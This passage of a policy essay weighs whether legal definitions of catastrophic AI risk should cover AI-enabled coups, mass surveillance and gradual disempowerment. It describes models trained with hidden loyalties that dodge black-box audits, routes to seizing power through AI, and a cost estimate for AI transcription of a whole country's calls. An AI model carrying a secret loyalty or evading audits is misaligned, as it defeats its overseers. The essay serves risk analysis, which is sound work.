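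Other federal proposals differ more from the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft Great American AI Act leaves out the words "single incident". Harm that adds up over time could therefore count toward the threshold, though if the draft otherwise follows the state laws, the harm would still have to come through one of the routes they list. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, covers much more. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, one of its defined terms covers loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious erosions of civil liberties and competition. That wording would include the grid failure, and arguably surveillance and a coup.

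Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other proposals now compete with it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

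The definition of catastrophe matters more in bills like these than in SB 53. Under SB 53, a developer can leave a danger its model poses out of its framework if the law doesn't list that danger. If a federal regulator could refuse approval only because of listed risks, it might have to approve a model that it thought would make a coup easy. SAFE's power to limit the growth of capabilities depends less on a list, since slower growth would also give people more time to deal with unlisted dangers.

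### Are the figures high or low?

Compared with other definitions of catastrophe, the state figures are very low.

| Definition | People harmed | Damage | Named route needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois act and the July FRONTIER Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, property only | Yes |
| SB 53 in July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in "rights in money or property" | Yes |
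| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties", with no figure | At least $500 million | Yes, or a comparable harm to public safety and security |
| British National Risk Register | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to many people | Tens of billions of dollars | No, but a risk should share four features |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No, but a risk must meet four other criteria |

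The British casualty threshold is about 20 times California's, and it counts only deaths. California's would be met by 51 serious injuries and no deaths, which a bad train crash can cause. The Forum's damage threshold is at least ten times California's, and OpenAI's is at least a hundred times California's, though the comparison is inexact because California's counts only property damage.

The British register covers disasters of every kind, from floods to pandemics, so its standard doesn't depend on how a disaster came about. The two approaches can give opposite results. An accidental blackout with 2,000 deaths meets the British standard but not California's. A model that escapes its developer's control and seriously injures 60 people is a catastrophe under California's law but falls far short of the British standard. The state laws are easier to understand as lists of dangerous things that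 a model might do, with a minimum amount of harm to exclude minor cases. The British approach would clearly be better for singling out the largest harms.

### Bright lines

One argument for precise definitions is fairness. Under SB 53, a developer faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It should be able to know in advance what those duties cover. If the law applied to any grave harm, an attorney general could argue after almost any disaster that the framework should have addressed it.

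A law that set a casualty or damage threshold without specifying the routes to that harm would also burden developers more. People use general-purpose models for medical questions, engineering calculations and much else, and an error in any of these could conceivably contribute to 50 serious injuries, so developers would be expected to think about all of them. Specifying routes lets a safety team concentrate on a few dangers that it knows how to study, which resembles Anthropic's reason for keeping its own list short.

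However, the thresholds provide less certainty than they appear to. The figure of 50 is exact, but "expert-level", "meaningful", "materially" and "single incident" all require judgement. Casualties can also be counted only after the event. A developer assessing a model before release has to forecast the harm, and nobody can forecast whether an attack would injure 45 people or 55.

Legislators could also widen the definition without giving up precise wording. Adding a fourth route, for critical infrastructure failures caused by a model, would cover the grid accident without changing the thresholds. Covering benefit denials and other cumulative harms would require both a new route and an end to the single-incident rule. Even those changes would not cover surveillance or a coup with few deaths, because counts of casualties and property damage don't measure lost freedom. Those risks need a different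 measure of severity, and nobody has yet proposed one as precise as a number. The argument for bright lines is therefore a much stronger reason to leave out surveillance than to leave out infrastructure accidents.

A narrow definition also limits whistleblower protection for company staff. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who warn of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. An employee who discovered that a customer was using a model to prepare a coup could not rely on that protection and would have to turn to California's general whistleblower law, which might not apply.

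Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year from 2027 to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. That review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York, from 2028, the office that administers the RAISE Act can recommend updates to any part of the law.

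## Should AI-enabled concentration of power be on the list?

Using AI to seize a government with few deaths would not count as a catastrophe under California's definition, and the EU Code leaves the subject largely to each developer's judgement. How serious this gap is depends on the kind of concentration. A developer can check whether someone has trained a hidden loyalty into its model, and it can restrict how its own executives use the model. It can do far less about an economy in which a few firms own most of the machines that do the work.

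### What makes a concentration of power extreme

Power is already distributed very unequally. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) points out that the three richest men are together worth over $1 trillion, and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies.

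In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Ordinary market dominance falls far short of AI-enabled concentration of power. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These shares could one day give somebody privileged access to AI, but for now Nvidia's customers can still vote, and a competition authority can still take the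 company to court. Most dictatorships don't qualify either. A general who seizes power with tanks and without AI may disempower millions of people, but may also be overthrown by their own officers.

People find out only afterwards whether power has become entrenched, so a developer could not use the full definition as a test. An entry on the list would have to cover earlier events, such as the seizure of one government. Hadshar regards such a seizure as a possible step towards extreme concentration, since no single government today makes all the important decisions, but it would already be a catastrophe for that country's citizens.

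### Why rulers need other people

Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army to close parliament. The plan works only if generals pass on the order, soldiers carry it out, and officials keep collecting taxes for a government that many of them think is illegitimate. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the other side, so the president has to persuade them, pay them or stay within the law. Company bosses also depend on people who can turn against them, such as boards and senior executives.

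AI could remove this constraint in stages. It would first take over some of the work of soldiers and officials, probably for ordinary reasons such as cost. The ruler would then need fewer people to carry out an order, and could more easily choose them for their loyalty. Once AI could do nearly all the work, people could no longer block an order by refusing to carry it out, because machines would do it instead. Ordinary citizens would lose leverage too, since a general strike does little damage if machines run the factories. The ruler could then use the same systems to stop opponents from organising, including through mass surveillance.

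Large undertakings have always needed many people. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A coup can need far fewer. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but elsewhere a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. So AI might only have to replace those few battalions, rather than a whole army, to make a coup more likely.

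The risk depends heavily on whom the AI obeys. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries about a fully automated drone army following unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to. But engineers could also build drones that refuse unlawful orders more reliably than frightened conscripts do, which would make coups harder.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

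Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. They identify three risk factors: AI systems openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to advanced capabilities.

A head of state could openly have military AI trained to obey whoever holds the office, without any conspiracy, and defend this as a clear chain of command. The danger might not show until the office holder gives an unlawful order and nobody in the chain can refuse it. Forethought's report proposes that developers write rules against helping with coups into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. It also proposes that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Amodei suggests giving a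 legal review panel or the courts an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and would ban their domestic use altogether. These rules are sensible, but somebody still has to decide which orders are lawful, perhaps within hours and while two sides both claim to be the government. Leaving that decision to the supreme court would not help much if the two sides also disagree about who sits on it.

A model with a hidden loyalty appears to behave normally while furthering the interests of one person or group. A company executive could arrange this, and so could a foreign intelligence service that got into the training process. The loyalty might also spread to later models, because AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If armies and ministries deployed those later models, the plotters would have models loyal to them in several institutions that should be checking one another.

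Forethought's report recommends that developers let several independent groups audit their models, and that they secure their systems so that insiders can't tamper with training. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that outside audits mostly missed a loyalty planted in a model, while checks of its training data did better. Developers rarely show outsiders that data, so an audit of the finished model alone would be a weak safeguard.

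Exclusive access to an AI model can be dangerous even if the model has no special loyalty to anyone. A few people at an AI company or in a government might have sole use of a model far better than anyone else's, and could set huge numbers of copies to work on weapons design, military planning or propaganda. Hadshar describes how an actor with a strong lead in hacking could break into many military AI systems at once, then disable them or use them to stage a coup. In a scenario Hadshar admits is "even more sci-fi", the group outthinks everyone else and persuades others to give up power.

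Companies already use some models that they have not released, and the gap between internal and public models could widen quickly if AI automates AI research. Forethought's main remedy is for developers to share capabilities, and information about them, with several independent bodies. For instance, a legislature could have access to the same model as the president's office.

Nobody is known to have staged such a coup, so the case for all three routes rests on reasoning and on the history of ordinary coups. The case also comes from a small group of people. Hadshar, who knows of only a few dozen people working on the risk, co-wrote the Forethought report and gave feedback on earlier versions of Stead and Hobbs' framework, so the agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

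### Getting rich enough to rule

A small group might also gain control without a coup. Hadshar describes an economic route in which a company automates AI research, and its models then improve faster than its rivals'. It gains a temporary monopoly that brings in trillions of dollars a year, which it can spend on lobbying, acquisitions and new technology. Meanwhile, automation lowers wages, and AI companies pay a growing share of taxes. Governments today have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, because such people work and pay taxes. That reason would disappear if most of the money came from a handful of firms.

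This route could end with one company or country outgrowing the rest of the world. Suppose a company began with 1% of the world economy and doubled in size every year, while everything else grew by 3%. It would have about half of the world economy after seven years and 99% after fourteen. This relies on the extreme assumption that for fourteen years no rival could catch up and no government could tax the company heavily or break it up. Hadshar accepts that there are many complications and lists forces that work against concentration. The first burst of progress might fizzle, and commercial competition might keep very good models available to everyone.

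Wealth and coups could also reinforce each other. A rich company can more easily place allies in government, and people who control what others read can hide what they are doing. Hadshar reports that experts disagree about which of these forces matters most.

The economic route is much harder to put in a company safety framework than the coup routes, because each step could be legal and no test of a model would reveal it. If no small group ended up in charge, the outcome would be closer to gradual disempowerment.

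### The case for listing it

A coup might kill few people on the day and still lead to enormous harm, because nobody could then stop the new rulers from persecuting their opponents or starting a war. The harm could also last. Dictators eventually die, and their generals have sometimes removed them sooner. Stead and Hobbs point out that AI could weaken both limits, since a ruler would no longer need the generals and the ruler's values could live on in the AI systems. Unlike a hospital that can restore its computers after a cyberattack, a population that has lost the means to resist may be unable to recover.

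Developers who accept loss of control as a credible risk should find it hard to dismiss coups. Both scenarios need AI that is capable enough to help seize power. Loss of control also requires the AI to pursue goals its developers did not intend, whereas a coup requires only a human who wants power, and there have always been many such people. Work on the two risks also overlaps. For example, a test for concealed goals may help find a hidden loyalty, and protecting a model against theft also makes it harder to tamper with. Hadshar thinks audits and internal security look quite tractable, whereas the economic forces may be very hard to change.

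### Objections

The list already covers some of this danger as misuse. A plotter who hacks an army's computers is carrying out a cyberattack, and one who deceives a whole electorate may be covered by the EU Code's entry on harmful manipulation. But these entries leave out the steps specific to this risk, such as a government openly buying obedient drones, which involves no hacking or deception, or an executive training a hidden loyalty into a model, which is different from a customer breaking the terms of service. The EU's definition of loss of control might be stretched to cover a hidden loyalty, on the grounds that the developer as an organisation can't reliably direct the model, but that reading is strained if the chief executive is the person secretly directing it.

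Constitutions and competition law exist to limit power, so one could leave AI-enabled concentration of power to them, as Amodei largely does. He warns in his essay of "a perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power", but the mandatory testing that Anthropic proposed alongside the essay would not cover that danger. He instead proposes legal remedies. In addition to the rules on autonomous weapons, anyone facing adverse government action would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

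Laws of this kind are needed, and a developer can't write them. But a constitution works only if people carry out court rulings, and AI might replace those people. A ruling would not stop an automated army unless someone had built the army's software to respond to it. Competition cases can also take years. Legal limits and safeguards in the models would support each other, so it makes little sense to treat them as alternatives.

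A harder problem is that people disagree about which concentrations of power are illegitimate. When an elected government dismisses officials and overrides regulators, its opponents may see tyranny where its supporters see democracy. In a March 2026 explanation of its model specification, OpenAI wrote that it does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, and that doing so would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Regulators would face the same difficulty. Amodei would let the US government block models, but only over the four risks that Anthropic wants tested, and with protections against political favouritism. If officials could block any model that might "concentrate power", they could use that authority against companies that support the opposition.

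A strong reason to keep any listing narrow is that people agree far more about preventing coups than about how rich an AI company should be allowed to become. Hardly anyone would publicly defend a model that has hidden loyalties or helps to cancel an election. Hadshar notes that even most powerful people have an interest in preventing a coup, because they might lose out to a rival.

Safety rules could make concentration worse. Large developers can more easily afford expensive evaluations, and a government that feared dangerous models might merge all the projects into one. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, the United States does this out of fear of China, and the leading company gets three of the nine seats on a secret council and slowly takes over.

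The objection that evaluations are expensive applies to the whole standard list, since developers already have to test for cyberattack and biological weapons. Legislators could exempt small developers from the extra duties. Listing concentration of power would at least oblige somebody to consider whether measures against other risks make it worse. For instance, if a developer restricts a model that is very good at hacking to a few trusted customers, it reduces the risk of cyberattack but gives those customers exclusive access to it. Releasing the model to everyone would avoid this, but would also give it to criminals. A reasonable compromise would be to share it with several bodies that don't answer to one another, such as a parliament and an independent auditor.

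### When the developer stands to gain

When a company tests its own AI for the risk of concentrating power, it may be the one that would gain the power. Even sincere executives may find it easy to believe that their own lead is good for the world. By contrast, no AI company would profit from a plague, so developers and the public want much the same result from a test for biological weapons, even if they disagree about the cost.

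Amodei has been unusually open about this. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted in January, Amodei found it "somewhat awkward" as a chief executive to write that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". The essay mentions the companies' data centres, expertise and daily contact with millions of users, whom they could "brainwash". A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power under way, which had happened "almost by accident". Amodei deserves credit for raising the problem, but being open about it does not limit a company's power.

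The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is an outside assessor. For this risk, the obvious outsider is the government, which may itself be planning to misuse the model. Amodei argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of such capable AI, and that each needs checks. His essay cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is independent of the company's managers and is supposed to keep them true to its mission. Such a body is useful only if executives can't overrule or replace it when they most want to. Several assessors who answer to different institutions would be safer, because plotters would have to corrupt all of them.

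### What listing would require

If a developer had to assess concentration of power as thoroughly as it assesses cyberattack, many of the checks would have to cover its own staff and procedures. The table lists possible checks.

| Route | What to check | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Whether the model helps simulated officials to defy a court or cancel an election | The model helps with an order that a human official would have a legal duty to refuse |
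| Hidden loyalty | The training data, the record of who changed it, and the model's behaviour in tests by several auditors | One person can alter training alone, or nobody can explain a change |
| Exclusive access | Logs of what staff and executives do with unreleased models | Someone uses a model without a log, or no outsider can inspect the logs |

These checks partly answer the complaint that nobody can measure this risk. An auditor can find out whether one engineer is able to retrain a model without a colleague's approval, even though no evaluation can predict whether a president will attempt a coup. Banks have similarly long required two people to approve large payments without first estimating how likely each employee is to steal.

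A model that refused every order of doubtful legality might paralyse a government in an emergency. The developer would have to decide how much of that risk to accept, which would be hard to judge. The economic route to concentrated power would need different measures, such as regular reports on who controls computing capacity, and regulators are better placed than developers to collect them.

### Company policies in late 2026

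Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold for concentration of power in its safety framework. Anthropic's recommended controls on chief executives come closest, but the company has not committed to them.

Elsewhere, the red-line principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rule out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". The principles don't name concentration of power, but using a model in a plot to cancel an election would surely break the last of these rules. The changes listed for the August 2026 update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern teenagers, false premises and honesty about what a model can do.

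In its March 2026 explanation, OpenAI points to another red line, a promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. System messages are instructions a company gives a model alongside the user's own. The promise is worth having, but a loyalty trained into the model would work without a system message.

OpenAI's principles for national security work are more explicit. The company commits to government uses that "strengthen democratic governance and avoid concentration of power", and refuses to support mass domestic surveillance. These principles cover what governments do with its tools, but not the separate problem of what the company's own executives might do with them.

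In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), pledges to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few", and wants democratic processes, not just AI labs, to shape key decisions about AI. But he expects that OpenAI may at times have to trade some of its users' empowerment for more resilience. The pledge has no test or threshold, so an outsider would find it very hard to show that OpenAI had broken it.

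## Should AI-enabled mass surveillance be on the list?

A group that has seized power still has to stop its opponents from organising, and surveillance is an old way to do it. Mass surveillance means watching all or much of a population without first suspecting anyone in particular. Governments could collect the data long before language models existed, but they never had enough people to read it.

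### From collecting to reading

*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (ACLU and CDT, 2026), a court filing by two American civil liberties groups, cites news reports that the US National Security Agency was recording and storing every mobile phone call in the Bahamas by 2014. Agencies also buy data. For two and a half years, the Defense Intelligence Agency bought location records from smartphones in the United States, and its staff needed only internal approval to search them. The US military also got location data from a supplier that collected it through ordinary apps, including a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app.

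A recorded call is of little use until somebody listens to it, identifies the speaker and connects the call to other information about them. AI can now do most of this. The ACLU and CDT give the example of a purchased dataset that shows the movements of thousands of phones without names or numbers. AI can match names to those phones faster than any human analyst, then add each owner's browsing records and social media posts.

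The Bahamas, with about 400,000 residents, is a convenient case for estimating the cost of monitoring a country's phone calls. Suppose calls there average ten minutes per resident per day and each call lasts four minutes. Speech recognition costs half a US cent per minute. A small language model costs $0.50 per million tokens it reads and $2 per million it writes, where a token is about three-quarters of a word. A minute of talk is about 200 tokens, and a short summary of a call is about 100. The alternative is to pay analysts $50,000 a year each to listen for six hours a day, 230 days a year, while taking notes.

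| Yearly task | Amount | Cost with AI | Cost with analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing or listening | 1.46 billion minutes | $7.3 million | $880 million |
| Reading the transcripts | 292 billion tokens | $146,000 | Included above |
| Writing 365 million summaries | 36.5 billion tokens | $73,000 | Included above |
| Total | | About $7.5 million | About $880 million |

AI would do the work for less than 1% of what analysts would cost. The prices are round assumptions, roughly in line with what developers charged the public for small models in 2025, but even at ten times the price, AI would cost less than a tenth as much as analysts. Speech recognition makes up almost all of the AI cost, so reading text messages would be far cheaper. Under the same assumptions, the work would cost $6.4 billion a year with AI and about $750 billion with analysts for a population the size of the United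 States.

AI removes a staffing obstacle as well as a financial one. Without AI, the Bahamas would need about 17,600 analysts for mass surveillance, or one in every 23 residents. East Germany's Stasi, a notoriously large secret police force, had about one full-time employee for every 180 residents.

People still have to act on the summaries, and mistakes would waste much of their time. If the model wrongly flagged one call in a thousand, the police would get 1,000 false leads a day. American police have already wrongly arrested at least 12 people after relying on mistaken face recognition matches, according to the ACLU and CDT. A government that mainly wants people to be afraid of talking might not mind a false flag rate of one in a thousand, but it would be a serious problem for a government that wants to convict only the guilty.

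### Does it suppress protest?

The most detailed evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether local police forces buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology works. Their data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog. They found that police bought more facial recognition AI in the quarter after an episode of unrest, along with more of the high-resolution cameras it needs.

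Testing whether the technology works was harder, because the places that buy it are already prone to unrest. The economists therefore used weather, since some conditions make protests more likely regardless of what the police have bought. The same weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had accumulated more AI. AI bought by other parts of government made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing rather than a general feature of places that buy a lot of technology.

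Police forces that bought more AI also hired fewer staff afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, which is some evidence that AI replaces people in this work. The contracts helped suppliers too. Two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49% more software products, and their chance of starting to export had tripled. Other governments may therefore be able to buy surveillance software that China's police paid to develop.

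Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. They measured unrest using a database built on news reports, so part of the drop they found could be a drop in reporting. They studied local protests over a few years, before governments had language models that could read everyone's messages. Their work is good evidence that AI helps police suppress protest, but much weaker evidence that it can make a government impossible to remove.

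The ACLU and CDT describe more recent examples in a court filing that argues for one side in a lawsuit. They say an American border agency's program analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop, and that the State Department uses AI to search social media for people with alleged terrorist sympathies. They don't estimate how many people have stopped posting or protesting as a result.

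### Anthropic and the Department of War

That lawsuit arose when Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude since 2024, according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Anthropic's terms prohibited such surveillance and "lethal autonomous warfare".

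In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the later appeal, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work but that mass domestic surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values". Amodei argued that any such surveillance that was legal was so only because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". Amodei objected to autonomous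 weapons mostly on the practical ground that current models were not reliable enough.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, DW reported. If all such surveillance is illegal, a contract limited to lawful uses already excludes it, and Anthropic's exception would not have restricted the department any further. The exception matters only if some of what Anthropic would call mass surveillance is lawful, and the purchases of location data suggest that some of it is.

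The department's other argument was about control. In an official memorandum, it pointed out that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and weights. It also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and said this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The worry is reasonable, since an army needs its planning software to keep working during an operation even if the supplier disapproves. But it would also apply to a supplier with no ethical objections and an unreliable product.

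On 27 February, the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. In March, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented and says Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions of dollars.

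The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans, but accepted in her order that the department is "free to select the AI vendor of its choice" (quoted in Law & Crime). The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

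On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to function, and the majority held that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

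On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings before. The exclusion remains in effect in the meantime, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department was already preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October.

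Both rulings concern how the government treated Anthropic, so they do not settle which kinds of AI surveillance are lawful. They do show that a developer takes a risk when it sets its own limits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Such safeguards can therefore work even with military customers, but the appeals court counted Anthropic's control over Claude's behaviour as part of the supply chain risk. A company that added mass surveillance to its safety framework and trained its models to refuse it might lose its military contracts.

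Anthropic's exception is also narrow. It protects only Americans, so it might not prevent the military from using Claude on every phone call in the Bahamas. The ACLU and CDT, which supported Anthropic in court, add that the company reportedly did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under the main US foreign intelligence law. That information can include Americans' messages to people abroad.

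### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security camera footage. It also bans using biometric data to infer someone's political opinions. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

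These bans mostly concern faces and bodies. None of them specifically prohibits transcribing and summarising a population's phone calls, which Europe leaves to its privacy laws. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company does the work. An intelligence agency could therefore use AI in ways that the Act prohibits for police.

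The EU Code's general wording on privacy lets a developer decide that surveillance is not a systemic risk of its model. The developer would have a fair argument, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and the Bahamas calculation needs only a small model. But more capable models could follow a lead through somebody's bank records, travel and old messages, as a detective would, and do this for everyone at once.

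In the United States, SB 53 exempts lawful federal activity, which is a broad category. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what the government can demand from phone and internet companies, but it doesn't cover purchases from data brokers, as the ACLU and CDT explain. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of a suspect's phone location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers the ruling narrow and believes it doesn't apply to data the agency buys.

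### A catastrophe or a violation of rights?

The case for calling mass surveillance catastrophic is that it could keep a bad government in power indefinitely. Opposition parties, protest movements and plots to remove a dictator all start with a few people discovering that they agree. A government that reads everyone's conversations could find those people before they had done anything. In an essay quoted by the ACLU and CDT, Amodei warned of AI that finds "pockets of disloyalty" so that a government can crush them while they are still small. Most of the harm would come later, from what the government did to people who could no longer organise against it.

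East Germany complicates the argument that mass surveillance could make a regime permanent. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the government still fell in 1989, when security forces did not stop mass protests. A ruler who can identify dissidents still needs police who are willing to act against them. Surveillance is therefore most likely to entrench a regime if AI also replaces the people who enforce its orders, as in an AI-enabled coup. Without that, the argument is plausible but unproven.

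The alternative is to treat mass surveillance as a violation of rights, which courts and legislatures already know how to handle. The NSA collected records of nearly every American phone call for almost a decade. After Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013, an appeals court ruled it unlawful and Congress ended the bulk collection. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle but found Britain's safeguards inadequate. These programmes did serious harm, but existing legal and political institutions were able to correct them.

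But correction required a leak, independent judges and a legislature willing to act. Governments can usually keep surveillance secret, and ACLU and CDT describe how American officials fight lawsuits over it by arguing that the plaintiffs can't show that anyone spied on them. Privacy law is a reasonable answer to surveillance in a country where courts can still stop it. Surveillance becomes potentially catastrophic when a government has used it to weaken the courts and the opposition, and privacy law no longer works at that point.

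Developers have the least influence over autocracies, which can download an open model and run it on their own computers. They have more influence over democratic governments that want the best models and still have to follow the law. This favours a narrow entry on the list, covering the use of AI to read a population's private communications or to link its records in search of political opponents. The entry would exclude a detective's search of one suspect's phone with a warrant. A developer could test for part of the risk by giving a model scattered records about fictional people and measuring how many it identifies, and at what cost.

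Listing the risk would make developers assess it, but a government could still switch to a supplier that assessed it and went ahead anyway. Only legislation could prevent that. If Congress prohibited this kind of surveillance, a contract for "any lawful use" would exclude it, and the limit would apply to every supplier.

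## Should gradual disempowerment be on the list?

Gradual disempowerment is the risk that AI removes governments' need for their citizens' work, taxes and obedience, without anybody seizing power. That need is part of the reason legislators care what voters want, and a law against mass surveillance works only while they have some reason to care. AI could also remove similar needs that keep companies and cultures useful to people.

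### How people could lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. People steer these systems partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems need them to function. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

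In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody pays them to work. If AI did the work instead, companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Culture has also depended on people to create it and pass it on. Harmful ideologies can spread, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI models can now write songs, arguments and propaganda, and may increasingly select what gets passed on. An ideology could then keep spreading among AI models even if it ruined the people who believed it.

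States have depended on their wider populations as well as on the soldiers and officials a coup would need. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments opened schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. Governments would have less reason to do either if AI did the work and the fighting.

A healthy state might correct an economy that drifts away from human interests, but the economy can also harm the state and culture. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Even a sensible remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the government replaces lost wages with a basic income, people can buy things again, but they now rely for income on a government that no longer depends on them.

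In the milder version, people live well but have little say in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but remain marginal in the countries around them. In the extreme version, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, which could end in human extinction.

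### Why no model has to misbehave

Suppose every AI model does exactly what its owner asks. A bank automates its lending because a rival has cut costs that way, and a ministry has a model draft regulations because the model works faster than the civil servants. Thousands of such decisions could together reduce the influence of people in general, even though nobody chose that outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put anyone who limits AI's role at a disadvantage. A company that insists on close human oversight could lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence might fall behind its rivals. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace.

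Making models more obedient wouldn't solve this problem, since obedient models are what the bank and the ministry already have.

### A government that no longer needs its workers

A simplified example shows how a government's incentives could change. Suppose a country taxes all income at 30%. Its schools and hospitals cost the government $80 billion a year, and wages would halve without them. AI then triples the size of the economy while total wages fall. The example ignores any effect of schools and hospitals on profits.

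| Billions of dollars a year | Before AI | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 450 | 150 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 135 | 45 |
| Tax on AI and other capital | 120 | 315 | 855 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Revenue lost if wages halve | 90 | 67.5 | 22.5 |
| Budget effect of closing schools and hospitals | −10 | +12.5 | +57.5 |

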